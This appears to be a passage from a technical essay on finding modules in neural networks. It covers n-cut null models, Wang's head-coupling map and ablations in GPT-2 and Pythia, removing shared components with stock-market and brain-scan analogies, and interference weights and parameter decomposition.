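The left matrix has rank one and no modules, and no division into two groups has an n-cut below 1. In the right matrix, we can separate the two neurons joined by the connection of 9 from the other six. The edges between the groups have a total weight of 6, and the groups have volumes of 24 and 48, so the n-cut is $6/24 + 6/48 = 0.375$. Every shuffle of these entries allows some division with an n-cut below 1, unless the shuffle only reorders the neurons. The network of hubs therefore looks less clusterable than its shuffles, and adding weak modules to it might not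 change that.

This could explain an odd result in the 2020 experiments, where five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. The experiments did not test this explanation.

Uneven degrees can also cause the opposite error. A few neurons with very weak connections to the rest of the network form a group with a low n-cut. Shuffling gives all neurons in a layer similar degrees, so the group disappears, and the original network looks modular by comparison. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts near zero for this reason, and retrained those networks until the value was clearly higher. Retraining removes the extreme cases, but milder ones remain.

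*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes a second baseline that shuffles only the non-zero weights. This preserves how many connections each neuron has, but not their total strength. The trained networks shown were more clusterable than these shuffled networks too.

A better null model would preserve each neuron's total weight. One way to build it is to pick two rows and two columns, which cross at four entries, then add a small amount to two diagonally opposite entries and subtract it from the other two. Repeating this many times without letting any entry become negative scrambles the blocks but leaves every row and column sum unchanged.

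### From layered networks to language models

This kind of graph does not apply directly to transformers, because no single weight connects one attention head to another, and how much information a head moves between two positions depends on the text.

An exploratory project in 2022 ran into these problems with two of Meta's OPT language models. A graph of the model's computation had no fixed size, because the number of connections in an attention layer depends on the number of tokens. The project then computed singular values of Jacobians to look for a bottleneck, a point where information passes through only a few directions. The residual stream carries its input forward, so the Jacobian of the whole model could not show one. Single attention layers had no clear bottleneck either, and the calculation required too much memory for long texts.

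The project also compared the models' activations on ten texts, including news articles, research papers and computer code. Texts of the same kind often produced similar activations, but this doesn't show that separate units processed them. In the outputs of individual heads, most of the difference between kinds of text came from one unusually large coordinate. The comparison gave no strong evidence for or against modules.

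### Measuring the coupling between two units

Wang's communication map, published in August 2026, avoids the problem of input length by using no text. It uses only the virtual weights $RW$ between a writer and a later reader, after folding in the normalization gains. It scores each pair with the coupling coefficient from the first section, $C = \|RW\|_F/(\|R\|_F\|W\|_F)$. $C^2$ is the average squared cosine between the reader's and writer's directions, weighted by the directions' shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ of each unit's squared gain. For two neurons, which have one direction each, $C$ is the absolute cosine between those directions.

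A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways, each with its own $R$. In K-composition the output affects the later head's keys, and $R$ is $W_{QK}$. In Q-composition it affects the queries, and $R$ is the transpose of $W_{QK}$. In V-composition it affects the content the later head moves, and $R$ is $W_{OV}$.

The chance level is easy to derive. If we rotate the writer's directions at random but keep its gains, each squared cosine averages $1/d$. The weights $p_k q_\ell$ add up to one, so $C^2$ also averages $1/d$, whatever the gains. Its variance does depend on them:

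$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2-\frac1d\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2-\frac1d\right)$$

$C^2$ therefore varies more by chance for units that concentrate their gain in a few directions. Wang uses this variance to express each pair's $C^2$ as a number of standard deviations from $1/d$.

Suppose that units in the same module spread their squared weight evenly over 32 directions, and that different modules use directions at right angles to each other. We then move 20 percent of every unit's squared weight to one extra direction shared by all units.

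| | No shared direction | 20% on a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| $C^2$ within a module | 0.031 | 0.060 |
| $C^2$ between modules | 0 | 0.040 |
| $C$ within a module | 0.177 | 0.245 |
| $C$ between modules | 0 | 0.200 |

The shared direction adds 0.04 to $C^2$ for every pair, or 31 times the chance level in a stream with 768 dimensions. It also leaves less weight for the module's own directions, so their contribution falls from 0.031 to $0.8^2/32 = 0.020$. Because $C$ measures shares, adding shared coupling reduces the extra coupling within groups, which it did not do in the earlier worked example.

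### What the map shows in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Wang counted the pairs that were at least two standard deviations from chance.

| Type of connection | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | 55% | 34% |
| Q-composition | 61% | 27% |
| V-composition | 25% | 65% |

For K-composition, 89 percent of pairs were far from chance. In a randomly initialized model of the same shape, only about 2 percent of pairs were that far above chance and 2 percent that far below. The averages for the seven trained models ranged from 70 to 89 percent.

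Thousands of head pairs in GPT-2 small have $C^2$ below the chance level of 1/768, which limits how widely the heads can share a direction. If a reader has a share $p$ of its squared weight on some direction and a writer has a share $q$ on the same one, $C^2$ is at least $pq$, so a pair below chance must have $pq < 1/768$. If every head had more than 3.6 percent of both its reading and its writing weight on one common direction, no pair could be below chance. GPT-2 small therefore has no direction that all its heads both read and write that strongly. The limit is loose, because 3.6 percent is 28 times an even share and a direction could still dominate many of the heads.

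Shared directions may play a larger role early in training. After 1,000 steps, 79 percent of K-composition pairs and 84 percent of Q-composition pairs in Pythia-2.8B were above chance, and none were below. In the finished model, 14 percent of K-composition pairs and 12 percent of Q-composition pairs were below chance. This may be because training first creates directions that most heads use, which raises the scores of nearly all pairs, and the heads separate later. The map alone can't confirm this, because other patterns of overlap could also raise most scores.

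Most pairs of neurons have a cosine similarity close to chance, but far more pairs are strongly connected than random directions would produce. Among the 623 million pairs in GPT-2 small, 140,927 have an absolute cosine above 0.2, where we would expect 14 by chance. The 2,066 pairs at or above 0.5 also tend to be active together, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Any direction the neurons share holds too little of their weight to noticeably raise the cosine of most pairs.

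### Comparing each pair with similar pairs

A graph that kept every head connection at least two standard deviations above chance would contain 47 percent of the possible edges. Wang therefore used a different null model for choosing edges. Each connection competes only with others of the same type whose heads are the same number of layers apart. Its score is

$$z = \frac{C - \mathrm{median}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

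where the median is that of the comparison group and MAD is the median distance from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation for normally distributed values. A standard correction for testing many edges at once then aims to keep false discoveries to 5 percent. This led to cutoffs between 2.8 and 3.2, and kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections (9,504 pairs times three types).

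The median and MAD matter here because a few strong connections hardly affect them. With the mean and standard deviation, strong connections inflated the estimated noise so much that 61 percent of the edges disappeared.

This null model discounts coupling that is typical of a comparison group, but it does not remove any direction from the weights, so it does not restore the contrast that the shared direction has reduced. In our example, the median $C$ is about 0.2 if most pairs are in different modules. If the spread is 0.02, pairs within a module score $(0.245-0.2)/0.02 \approx 2.2$, which is too low to keep. Without the shared direction, they would have scored about 8.8 with the same spread.

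It also doesn't remove hubs. Suppose two heads in different modules each have 40 percent of their squared weight on the shared direction, twice as much as the other heads. Their $C$ is 0.4, so they score 10 and get an edge. The remaining edges can therefore come from modules or from units that use a shared direction more than usual.

A 5 percent false discovery rate does not rule this out, because a false discovery here is a connection whose true strength is no greater than is typical of its comparison group. Edges between components that rely heavily on a shared direction are stronger than that, so they count as true discoveries.

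### Five communities

To group the heads, Wang ignored the direction of each connection, linked two heads if at least one of the three types had passed the test, and weighted each link by the number of types that passed. The main connected part of the graph had 133 heads and 717 links. The Louvain algorithm, which searches for a division with high modularity ($Q$), split it into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with $Q = 0.283$. Each community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

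The division was fairly stable. Of ten runs with different random seeds, nine produced five communities and one produced six, and $Q$ ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. But this only tests whether the algorithm finds similar groups in the same graph. Wang does not compare $Q$ with its value in random graphs where each head has the same number of links as in the real one.

Such a comparison matters because an algorithm that maximizes $Q$ finds a positive value even in a random graph. We can roughly estimate how large that value might be using the spectral methods from the worked example. In the real graph, each head has an average of 10.8 links, and 8.2 percent of all possible links are present. If the same number of links were placed at random, the relaxed $Q$ for two groups would be about

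$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.082}{10.8}} \approx 0.29$$

An actual division into two groups would score lower than this relaxed value, but allowing more groups would raise the score again. A $Q$ of 0.283 is therefore not clear evidence of modules. A proper null model would also have to account for layers, because heads in the same layer cannot be linked, and about 6 percent of pairs one to five layers apart are linked, compared with 11 to 14 percent of pairs at least seven layers apart.

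The placement of known heads is better evidence. Induction heads let a model copy from earlier in a text by finding a previous occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Wang identified five of them from their attention patterns, and all five were in the 30-head community in every run. If the five were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, they would all be in the same community about 0.2 percent of the time.

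### Deleting the community with the induction heads

Wang then tested whether this community was responsible for copying. The model read 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Since random tokens are unpredictable, the drop in loss from the first pass to the repeat measures how well the model copies. Wang replaced the output of each head in the community with its average and measured copying again.

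| Heads replaced by their average in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying lost | Copying lost with matched random heads (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Also without one known helper head | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |

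The helper head copies information from the previous token, which induction heads need. Removing it alone reduced copying by only 1.9 percent. Removing it and the other 24 heads together did far more damage than removing them separately, which suggests that they can partly substitute for one another.

The comparison with random heads is less demanding than it looks, because the random sets did not have to include any induction heads. Removing the five induction heads and 25 random others would better test whether the rest of the community matters. The result for the 24 remaining heads is also weak evidence by itself, because removing one of the five random control sets destroyed 36.1 percent of copying. The strongest evidence for the community's boundary is the result for the 25 heads without the induction heads, where removing a random control set never destroyed more than 3.5 percent of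 copying.

GPT-2 medium behaved much like the small model, losing 93.4 percent of its copying. The result in Pythia-2.8B is harder to interpret. Removing the community destroyed 97.1 percent of copying, while removing the same number of heads from outside it destroyed 2.9 percent. But the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it is hardly a small module. Wang didn't ablate the other communities in any model, so we don't know whether they have functions of their own.

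### Deleting two widely used directions

The same measure can identify directions instead of groups. Wang gave each head's query, key, value and output matrix, as well as the embedding and unembedding matrices, one equal vote in a pooled matrix:

$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The top eigenvectors of $S$ are the directions with the greatest total coupling to these matrices. From the ten strongest, Wang chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token. In GPT-2 this choice uses only the weights, but the Pythia models have no matrix of position vectors, so for them it requires activations.

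Wang deleted the two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the final prediction. For comparison, Wang also deleted the two directions in which the activations vary most and the two largest outlier dimensions. Each cell shows how much the model's copying declined, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Two directions from the weights | Activation principal components | Outlier dimensions |
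|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 57.5%, +4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 71.2%, +5.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | −19.0%, +1.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 35.4%, +2.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 83.5%, +6.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 36.5%, +8.4 |

Deleting two random directions reduced copying by at most 3 percent and raised the loss by at most 0.2. The two chosen directions are clearly important, but how we describe them should depend on how much deleting them harms the prediction of ordinary text. A rise of 1.6 in the loss multiplies perplexity by about 5, while a rise of 8.6 multiplies it by more than 5,000. A model guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a total loss of only about 10.8. The Pythia models therefore lost nearly all ability to predict text, and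 copying failed as part of that general breakdown.

The effect was much more specific in GPT-2 small. The loss on the first copy of the random tokens rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, while the loss on the second copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89. Deleting the activation principal components instead raised the loss on the first copy to 18.40, so much of that damage was general. Deleting activation components destroyed slightly more copying in two of the three models, so the advantage of the directions computed from the weights in GPT-2 is that deleting them does less damage to everything else.

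As with zeroing in the previous section, some of the damage could come from losing a direction's average value or from rescaling the other coordinates. Mean replacement would help rule this out.

The results for GPT-2 suggest that a direction with a specific function can also be one of the strongest in the pooled weights. Many heads may use positional information, but copying depends on it especially heavily. Subtracting such a direction from the graph as background might also remove connections that hold the induction community together. Wang did not test this by recomputing the communities without the two directions.

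We also don't know how many heads share the two directions, though we could measure this with their participation ratios over heads. Strength alone was a poor guide to function. In Pythia-160M, deleting the two strongest eigenvectors, regardless of their positional content, reduced copying by only 46 percent.

### Coupling between whole layers

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured a different kind of coupling in more than 30 language models. Their units are transformer blocks, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP layer. For a given text, they compute the Jacobian of what each block adds to the residual stream. This Jacobian excludes the identity matrix that complicated MadHatter's measurement.

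To compare blocks with Jacobians $J$ and $J'$, they take the top $K$ singular vectors of $J'$, collected in $U'$ and $V'$, and calculate

$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\|U'^\top J V' - S\|_F}{\sum_{k=1}^K \sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $J$ and $S$ is the diagonal matrix of its top $K$. If the two blocks have the same top singular vectors in the same order, $c_K$ is 1.

Aubry and colleagues found that the top singular vectors of different blocks aligned in trained models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia-12B, the alignment strengthened during training, especially between neighboring blocks. These results, measured in running models, are evidence that dominant directions recur from layer to layer.

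High block coupling can mean that layers perform similar operations side by side, and it does not show that one block reads what another writes. If two blocks both have the Jacobian $\sigma u v^\top$, with $u$ and $v$ orthogonal, their singular vectors match perfectly, so $c_1 = 1$. But each block writes only along $u$ and reads only along $v$, so the product of the two Jacobians is zero. $C$ would also be zero for a writer and a reader with these matrices.

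Jacobian coupling depends on the input text, whereas the weight graph includes connections that the model may never use on a given text. But Jacobian coupling treats each block as a single unit, so it can't show which heads or neurons form a module. One could compute Jacobians for individual heads, then check whether the strongest connections in the weight graph also have large effects when the model runs.

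Models with stronger block coupling scored higher on standard benchmarks, with an $R^2$ of 0.8. Benchmark scores were more strongly related to coupling than to parameter count, depth or width. This suggests that aligned directions often accompany good performance, but it does not show that they cause it. Some models in the sample are also related to each other, so they may not count as independent evidence.

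## Subtracting the shared component and examining the remainder

Wang's map of GPT-2 small still contains any coupling that comes from directions many heads share. Some methods of removing this coupling produce new weights, which would change the model's behavior if we ran it with them, while others change only how we describe the model.

| Procedure | Formula | Assumption | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
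| Remove the top $K$ singular terms | $W' = W - \sum_{k\le K}\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ | The strongest terms of each matrix are the shared ones | The model |
| Project out a direction $s$ | $R' = R(I-ss^\top)$, $\;W' = (I-ss^\top)W$ | The units share one direction, and we know it | The model |
| Standardize coordinates | $z_k = (x_k-m_k)/\tau_k$ | The shared component lies along single coordinates | The analysis |
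| Fold a constant into a bias | $Rx+b = R(x-\mu)+(b+R\mu)$ | The activation hardly varies | The analysis |
| Subtract a null model | $B_{ij} = A_{ij}-P_{ij}$ | $P$ describes a graph without modules | The analysis |

One can also alter the weights only to build a graph from them, without running the altered model. That graph describes a different model from the original, possibly a much worse one. For example, Shihab and colleagues' deletions badly hurt Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning.

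### Procedures that alter the weights

Removing the top singular terms from each matrix separately deletes whatever is strong, whether or not other units share it. It also changes coupling coefficients unrelated to the deleted terms, because $C$ measures shares of a unit's squared size. If the deleted terms held 35 percent of a head's squared size, the share of every remaining direction grows by a factor of 1/0.65, or about 1.5, and so does the head's $C^2$ with any unit that used only those directions.

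Projection removes the same direction from every unit. The connection between a writer and a reader becomes

$$R'W' = RW - (Rs)(s^\top W)$$

so a pair loses a lot of coupling only if both units use $s$. In the previous section's example, a shared direction with 20 percent of every unit's squared weight raised $C^2$ between modules from 0 to 0.04. Projecting it out and dividing by the new norms restores the original values exactly.

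The estimate of $s$ does not have to be perfect. Suppose it has a squared cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, and the rest of it points in a direction no unit uses. $C^2$ between modules then falls from 0.04 to 0.0006, which is below the chance level for GPT-2 small. With a squared cosine of 0.5, it falls only to 0.012, still more than nine times chance. Such a poor estimate most likely comes from taking the direction from activations, since a coordinate with huge activations may have only an average share of the weights. Another mistake is to project before folding in the normalization gains.

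### Procedures that alter only the description

Standardizing worked well for Timkey and van Schijndel, who were comparing activations, but it is harder to justify for a graph of the weights. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations $\tau_k$, the reader becomes $RD$ and the writer becomes $D^{-1}W$. Their product is still $RW$, but their norms change, and so does $C$.

In the earlier example, a reader and a writer each have 5 percent of their squared weight on one outlier dimension, which puts their $C^2$ at about 2.8 times chance. If the standard deviation of that dimension is ten times that of the others, standardizing raises the reader's share to 84 percent and lowers the writer's to 0.05 percent. $C^2$ drops to half the chance level, although the connection between the reader and the writer has not changed. A block pattern that appears only after standardizing may therefore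 come from the choice of units of measurement.

Folding a constant into a bias is the safest procedure because it leaves the model's function and all its weights unchanged. Since the weights don't change, it can't remove a hub from a graph built from them. It helps only with graphs built from activations, where a constant can make many units appear to carry the same information.

The constant has to be right for each token. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation averages 2,557, but only at a few tokens. In a text of 100 tokens with one such value, the mean over all positions would be about 26, which is wrong everywhere. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use several means instead. They write the stream vector at position $t$ of text $c$ as

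$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{rest}_{c,t}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is how far the average at that position differs from it, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is how far the average of that text does. A massive activation at the first token then goes into $\mathrm{pos}_1$ and does not distort the other positions.

In attention, if a token's vector is $\mu_j + \varepsilon_j$, its score from position $i$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mu_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\varepsilon_j$. The first term depends on $x_i$, so we can treat the contribution of $\mu_j$ as a constant in the key but not in the score.

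Subtracting a null model $P$ from the graph does not change the weights or activations. The result depends on the choice of $P$. Newman's version uses the degrees of the units, and Wang's uses the median of similar pairs. Researchers who study stock prices have developed another version in more detail.

### The market mode in stock prices

Most stocks rise and fall together with the market, which makes a correlation matrix of stock returns look like one connected mass. Correlations measured over a limited number of days also contain noise. MacMahon and Garlaschelli therefore split the matrix into three parts according to its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$:

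$$C = \underbrace{\sum_{\lambda_i\le\lambda_+}\lambda_i v_iv_i^\top}_{\text{random}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\lambda_+<\lambda_i<\lambda_1}\lambda_i v_iv_i^\top}_{\text{group}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1v_1v_1^\top}_{\text{market}}, \qquad \lambda_+ = \left(1+\sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of stocks, $T$ the number of days and $\lambda_+$ the upper edge of the bulk. For 445 stocks in the S&P 500 over 2,500 trading days, the bulk ends near 2, while the largest eigenvalue is about 175. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of stocks, so the market mode accounts for 39 percent of the total. All the entries of its eigenvector have the same sign, as we would expect of a shared component.

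Ordinary modularity put all 445 stocks into one community. A null model of independent stocks gave the same result, because the market mode makes every pair look related. When MacMahon and Garlaschelli included the random part and the market mode in the null model, they got five communities. The same procedure split 78 British stocks into five communities and 193 Japanese stocks into four, where ordinary modularity had again found only one. Some industries, such as energy and finance in the American data, were concentrated in one community, but most communities mixed several industries.

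They also tested the method on 1,000 artificial series in eight known groups of 35 to 215. Each series was the sum of a signal shared by its group, a signal shared by all the series, and its own noise. The method recovered the groups perfectly or almost perfectly, even when the global signal and the noise were both stronger than the group signal.

This test is easier than the problem in a transformer, because the global signal had the same strength in every series. In our worked example, subtraction began to damage the groups when some units used the shared direction more than others. The artificial data also had much less noise, because each series had 50 times as many time points as there were series, compared with fewer than six times as many for the American stocks.

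MacMahon and Garlaschelli acknowledge that the largest eigenvector is only approximately a market mode, that removing it can alter the information in the rest, and that there is more than one way to filter out the market and the noise. Their method can also be extended to find modules within modules by repeating the whole split on the original correlations among the members of each community. The top component is then whatever those members share, including the community's own signal, and removing it can reveal smaller groups.

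The subtracted part can have a structure of its own. *Exploring the core-periphery and community structure in the financial networks* (Pawanesh, Ansari and Sahni, 2024) applied a similar split to 140 and 312 Indian stocks over 13 years. The group part showed communities more clearly than the full matrix did, while the market mode showed a core of closely linked stocks surrounded by a periphery of stocks with few links to one another. However, portfolios based on the communities of the full matrix performed better than those based on the group part, so removing the market mode discarded information that was useful for investing.

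A similar split for transformers would need a different estimate of the noise. The formula for stocks includes $T$ because correlations become more accurate with more days of data. Trained weights are a single fixed set of numbers, so they have no equivalent of $T$. The bulk expected from noise in a coupling table therefore has to be estimated by simulation, for example by giving every unit random directions while keeping its singular values.

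### Negative correlations that subtraction creates

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain scans. They often remove the global signal, the average activity of the whole brain, from each region's activity. Some pairs of regions then become negatively correlated, and researchers have disagreed about whether these regions really work against each other.

The arithmetic alone guarantees some negative values. Let $x_i$ be the activity of region $i$ over time and $g$ the average over all $N$ regions. Regressing out $g$ leaves

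$$x_i' = x_i - \beta_i\, g, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

The coefficients $\beta_i$ average exactly 1, so the $x_i'$ add up to zero at every moment. Each region's covariances with all regions, including itself, therefore also add up to zero:

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(x_i',x_j') = -\mathrm{Var}(x_i')$$

Every region that still varies must have a negative covariance with at least one other region, whatever the brain was doing.

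The size of the effect depends on the number of independent groups. Suppose the regions form $k$ groups of equal size, with identical activity within each group and no relation between groups. After the regression, the correlation between groups is $-1/(k-1)$. With 144 groups this is −0.007, which hardly matters. With five groups it is −0.25, and with two it is −1, so two unrelated groups appear perfectly anticorrelated.

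Global signal regression turns out to be the same operation as subtracting Newman's null model from a covariance matrix. If $X$ is the sum of all the series, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i',x_j') = \mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,X)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The degree $d_i$ of series $i$ in a covariance matrix is $\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,X)$, and the total weight $2m$ is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, so the last term is $d_id_j/2m$. MacMahon and Garlaschelli derive this term for standardized series but argue against using it for correlations because it is biased when groups differ in size.

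One of their examples has eight unrelated groups of between 4 and 502 members, with identical members within each group. The expected correlation within the largest group is 0.75, so subtracting it leaves only 0.25 of the true correlation of 1. Subtraction leaves almost all of the correlation within the smallest group. It also changes the correlation between the two largest groups from a true value of zero to −0.37. After subtraction, the largest group is the hardest to detect. Subtracting values predicted from degrees worked well in our example partly because both groups were the same size.

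Removing the market mode also forces some of the remaining correlations to be negative, because the other eigenvectors are orthogonal to one whose entries are all positive, so each must contain both signs. The search for communities also limits which correlations can appear between groups. Merging communities $A$ and $B$ changes the modularity in proportion to the sum of the remaining correlations between them. If that sum were positive, merging them would increase the modularity, so the best division can't contain two communities with a positive sum between them. The negative correlations between groups of stocks are therefore partly a product of the method.

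As in the worked example, negative entries in the remainder of a coupling table are therefore not evidence that modules inhibit one another.

### Splitting heads into singular components

Some of the closest evidence in transformers comes from separating each head into components rather than subtracting a shared component from all heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied how heads in GPT-2 small pass information to one another when the model completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Earlier work had found that duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid, and mover heads copy the other name to the output.

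Merullo and colleagues computed the coupling coefficient between whole heads, the same measure that Wang later used. The results were too noisy to be useful because pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split the $W_{OV}$ matrix of each writing head into its 64 rank-one singular components and scored each component separately. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) scored five standard deviations above that head's average with mover head 9.9. The highest of 64 random scores would typically be two to three standard deviations above average, so a score this high is unlikely to be chance.

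The formula for $C^2$ explains why the whole head gave a weaker signal. If $C_\ell$ is the coefficient for the writer's $\ell$-th component alone, and $q_\ell$ is that component's share of the squared size, then

$$C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2$$

Suppose one component holds 2 percent of a head's squared size and has a $C_\ell^2$ of 0.1 with some reader, while the other components are at chance. That component's score is 77 times chance, but the whole head's $C^2$ is only 2.5 times chance. Most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small already differ clearly from chance, so a connection like this would be easy to miss.

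Merullo and colleagues deleted components one at a time and measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 percent, but had little effect in head 7.3. They also replaced the output of an inhibition head with a multiple of a single component's direction. Depending on the multiple, the mover head attended less to either the first or the second name, whatever the names were. The component therefore seems to encode a position in a list.

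Removing the top singular terms can also remove useful components. The useful component in head 8.6 is its third strongest. In inhibition head 8.10, the component used to control the name is the second strongest, and duplicate-token head 3.0 passes information through its second and third. Deleting the top three terms of every head would remove all of these channels, along with any component that many heads share.

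Merullo and colleagues started from heads whose interactions were already known, and they did not find a similar channel from previous-token heads to induction heads. Their components show that two heads communicate, but not that a larger group forms a module. One could look for modules by treating each singular component, rather than each head, as a node, which would give 9,216 nodes for GPT-2 small instead of 144.

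### What remains after position

In GPT-2, part of what many heads share seems to be information about position. The two strong directions that Wang deleted were the most positional of the top ten, and Song and Zhong found that position accounts for much of the size of the residual stream. After subtracting the overall mean, Song and Zhong compared the largest singular value of the positional part with that of the whole stream. The ratio averaged 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, depending on the text, but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. The positional part also had a low estimated rank, about 11 in GPT-2.

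Song and Zhong used this to take apart the query-key matrices of individual heads. They report that most heads have roughly the form

$$W_{QK} \approx VLV^\top + D + \text{noise}$$

The columns of $V$ are the main directions of the positional part, $L$ is a small matrix that describes how the head compares positions, and $D$ is diagonal. To see this structure, they set the diagonal aside, rotated the rest so that the positional directions came first, and set small entries to zero. In many heads of a middle layer of GPT-2, most of the remaining entries were in a corner of about 20 × 20.

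Without the positional part, the main visible structure is the diagonal, which adds $\sum_k D_{kk}\,x_k y_k$ to the score between vectors $x$ and $y$. If the diagonal entries are positive, the score is high when the two vectors have similar values in the same coordinates, so the head can match a token with similar tokens. This fits Song and Zhong's analysis of attention scores, which found that attention to identical tokens in induction heads came mainly from the non-positional parts of both vectors, while attention to neighboring tokens came mainly from the positional parts.

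Subtracting the dominant part therefore revealed a comparison between individual tokens but no larger blocks. This is not evidence against modules, because the rows and columns of $W_{QK}$ are coordinates of the residual stream, not units. Blocks of heads could exist without appearing in any single head's matrix.

The "noise" in this decomposition may also have structure. $W_{QK}$ has a rank of at most 64 in GPT-2 small, while a diagonal matrix with 768 nonzero entries has a rank of 768, so such a diagonal matrix cannot be the whole remainder. A head might compare two vectors using only a random 64-dimensional subspace, weighting every direction in it equally. Its matrix would have diagonal entries of about 0.083 and off-diagonal entries of about 0.01, so the diagonal would stand out. But the diagonal would account for only about 9 percent of the sum of squared entries. The other 91 percent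 would look like noise, even though it specifies which subspace the head uses. Setting small entries to zero would delete much of the head's function.

### Interference between features

The remainder may also contain many connections that do nothing useful. Models appear to represent more features (properties of the input, such as a particular language) than the residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then can't all be at right angles. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between different directions is at least

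$$\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}$$

With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the average squared cosine between features is 0.0037, or a typical cosine of 0.06. A feature that writes to the residual stream will therefore slightly affect many unrelated features.

Subtracting a shared component does not remove the interference between features that are spread out as evenly as possible, because their overlaps use all 256 dimensions equally and so have no dominant direction. This interference stays in the remainder and makes up a larger share of it than of the original weights.

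*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Anthropic researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights, which directly connect tokens, positions, features and outputs. They estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions and, for a sample, whether removing the weight lowers or raises the loss.

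One of the largest connections from the token "IN" made the model more likely to predict "utions" next. This sequence never occurs in the training data, so the connection could only make predictions worse. Because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, keeping only the largest weights in the remainder would not separate real connections from interference.

Deleting the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The model was still dense, since almost half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Tens of percent were helpful by a statistically significant margin. But an estimated 2.4 percent of the weights provided 90 percent of the total benefit.

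Large weights can also cancel each other. One feature activated mainly at line breaks in code, yet its largest positive inputs came from token positions. Position reached the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant value. In a graph of the direct connections, position would have looked like a strong shared input, although its combined effect was close to that of a bias.

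The Transformer Circuits Thread model has only one layer and no normalization, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. But the geometric argument does not depend on model size. Before we interpret a block in the remainder, we should check that its connections affect the model's output.

### Splitting weights by use instead of size

All the weight-based procedures so far choose components by their strength. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, choose them by when the model needs them. Their method learns to write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

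$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

As in a singular value decomposition, each part reads one direction and writes another, but the directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more parts than the rank of the matrix. The training objective rewards using as few parts as possible at each token. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other parts is weakened or removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

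Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to the 24 matrices in the four layers of a language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, but the model only ever used about 10,000. It needed 205 of those, or about 2 percent, at a typical token.

In such a decomposition, a shared component could appear as a part needed at nearly every token. In the layer examined most closely, one part of the query matrix was needed at 96.7 percent of tokens and one part of the key matrix at 99.8 percent. These were also the largest parts of their matrices, and both had substantial weight in several heads. Because the objective penalizes parts that are needed often, the method is less likely to have created these two unnecessarily.

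Together, these parts raise the attention score between a token and the tokens just before it. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts changed average attention very little. The largest and most widely used component here is therefore a mechanism for attending to the last few tokens. Subtracting it might help reveal modules, but the resulting graph would omit a mechanism the model uses almost constantly.

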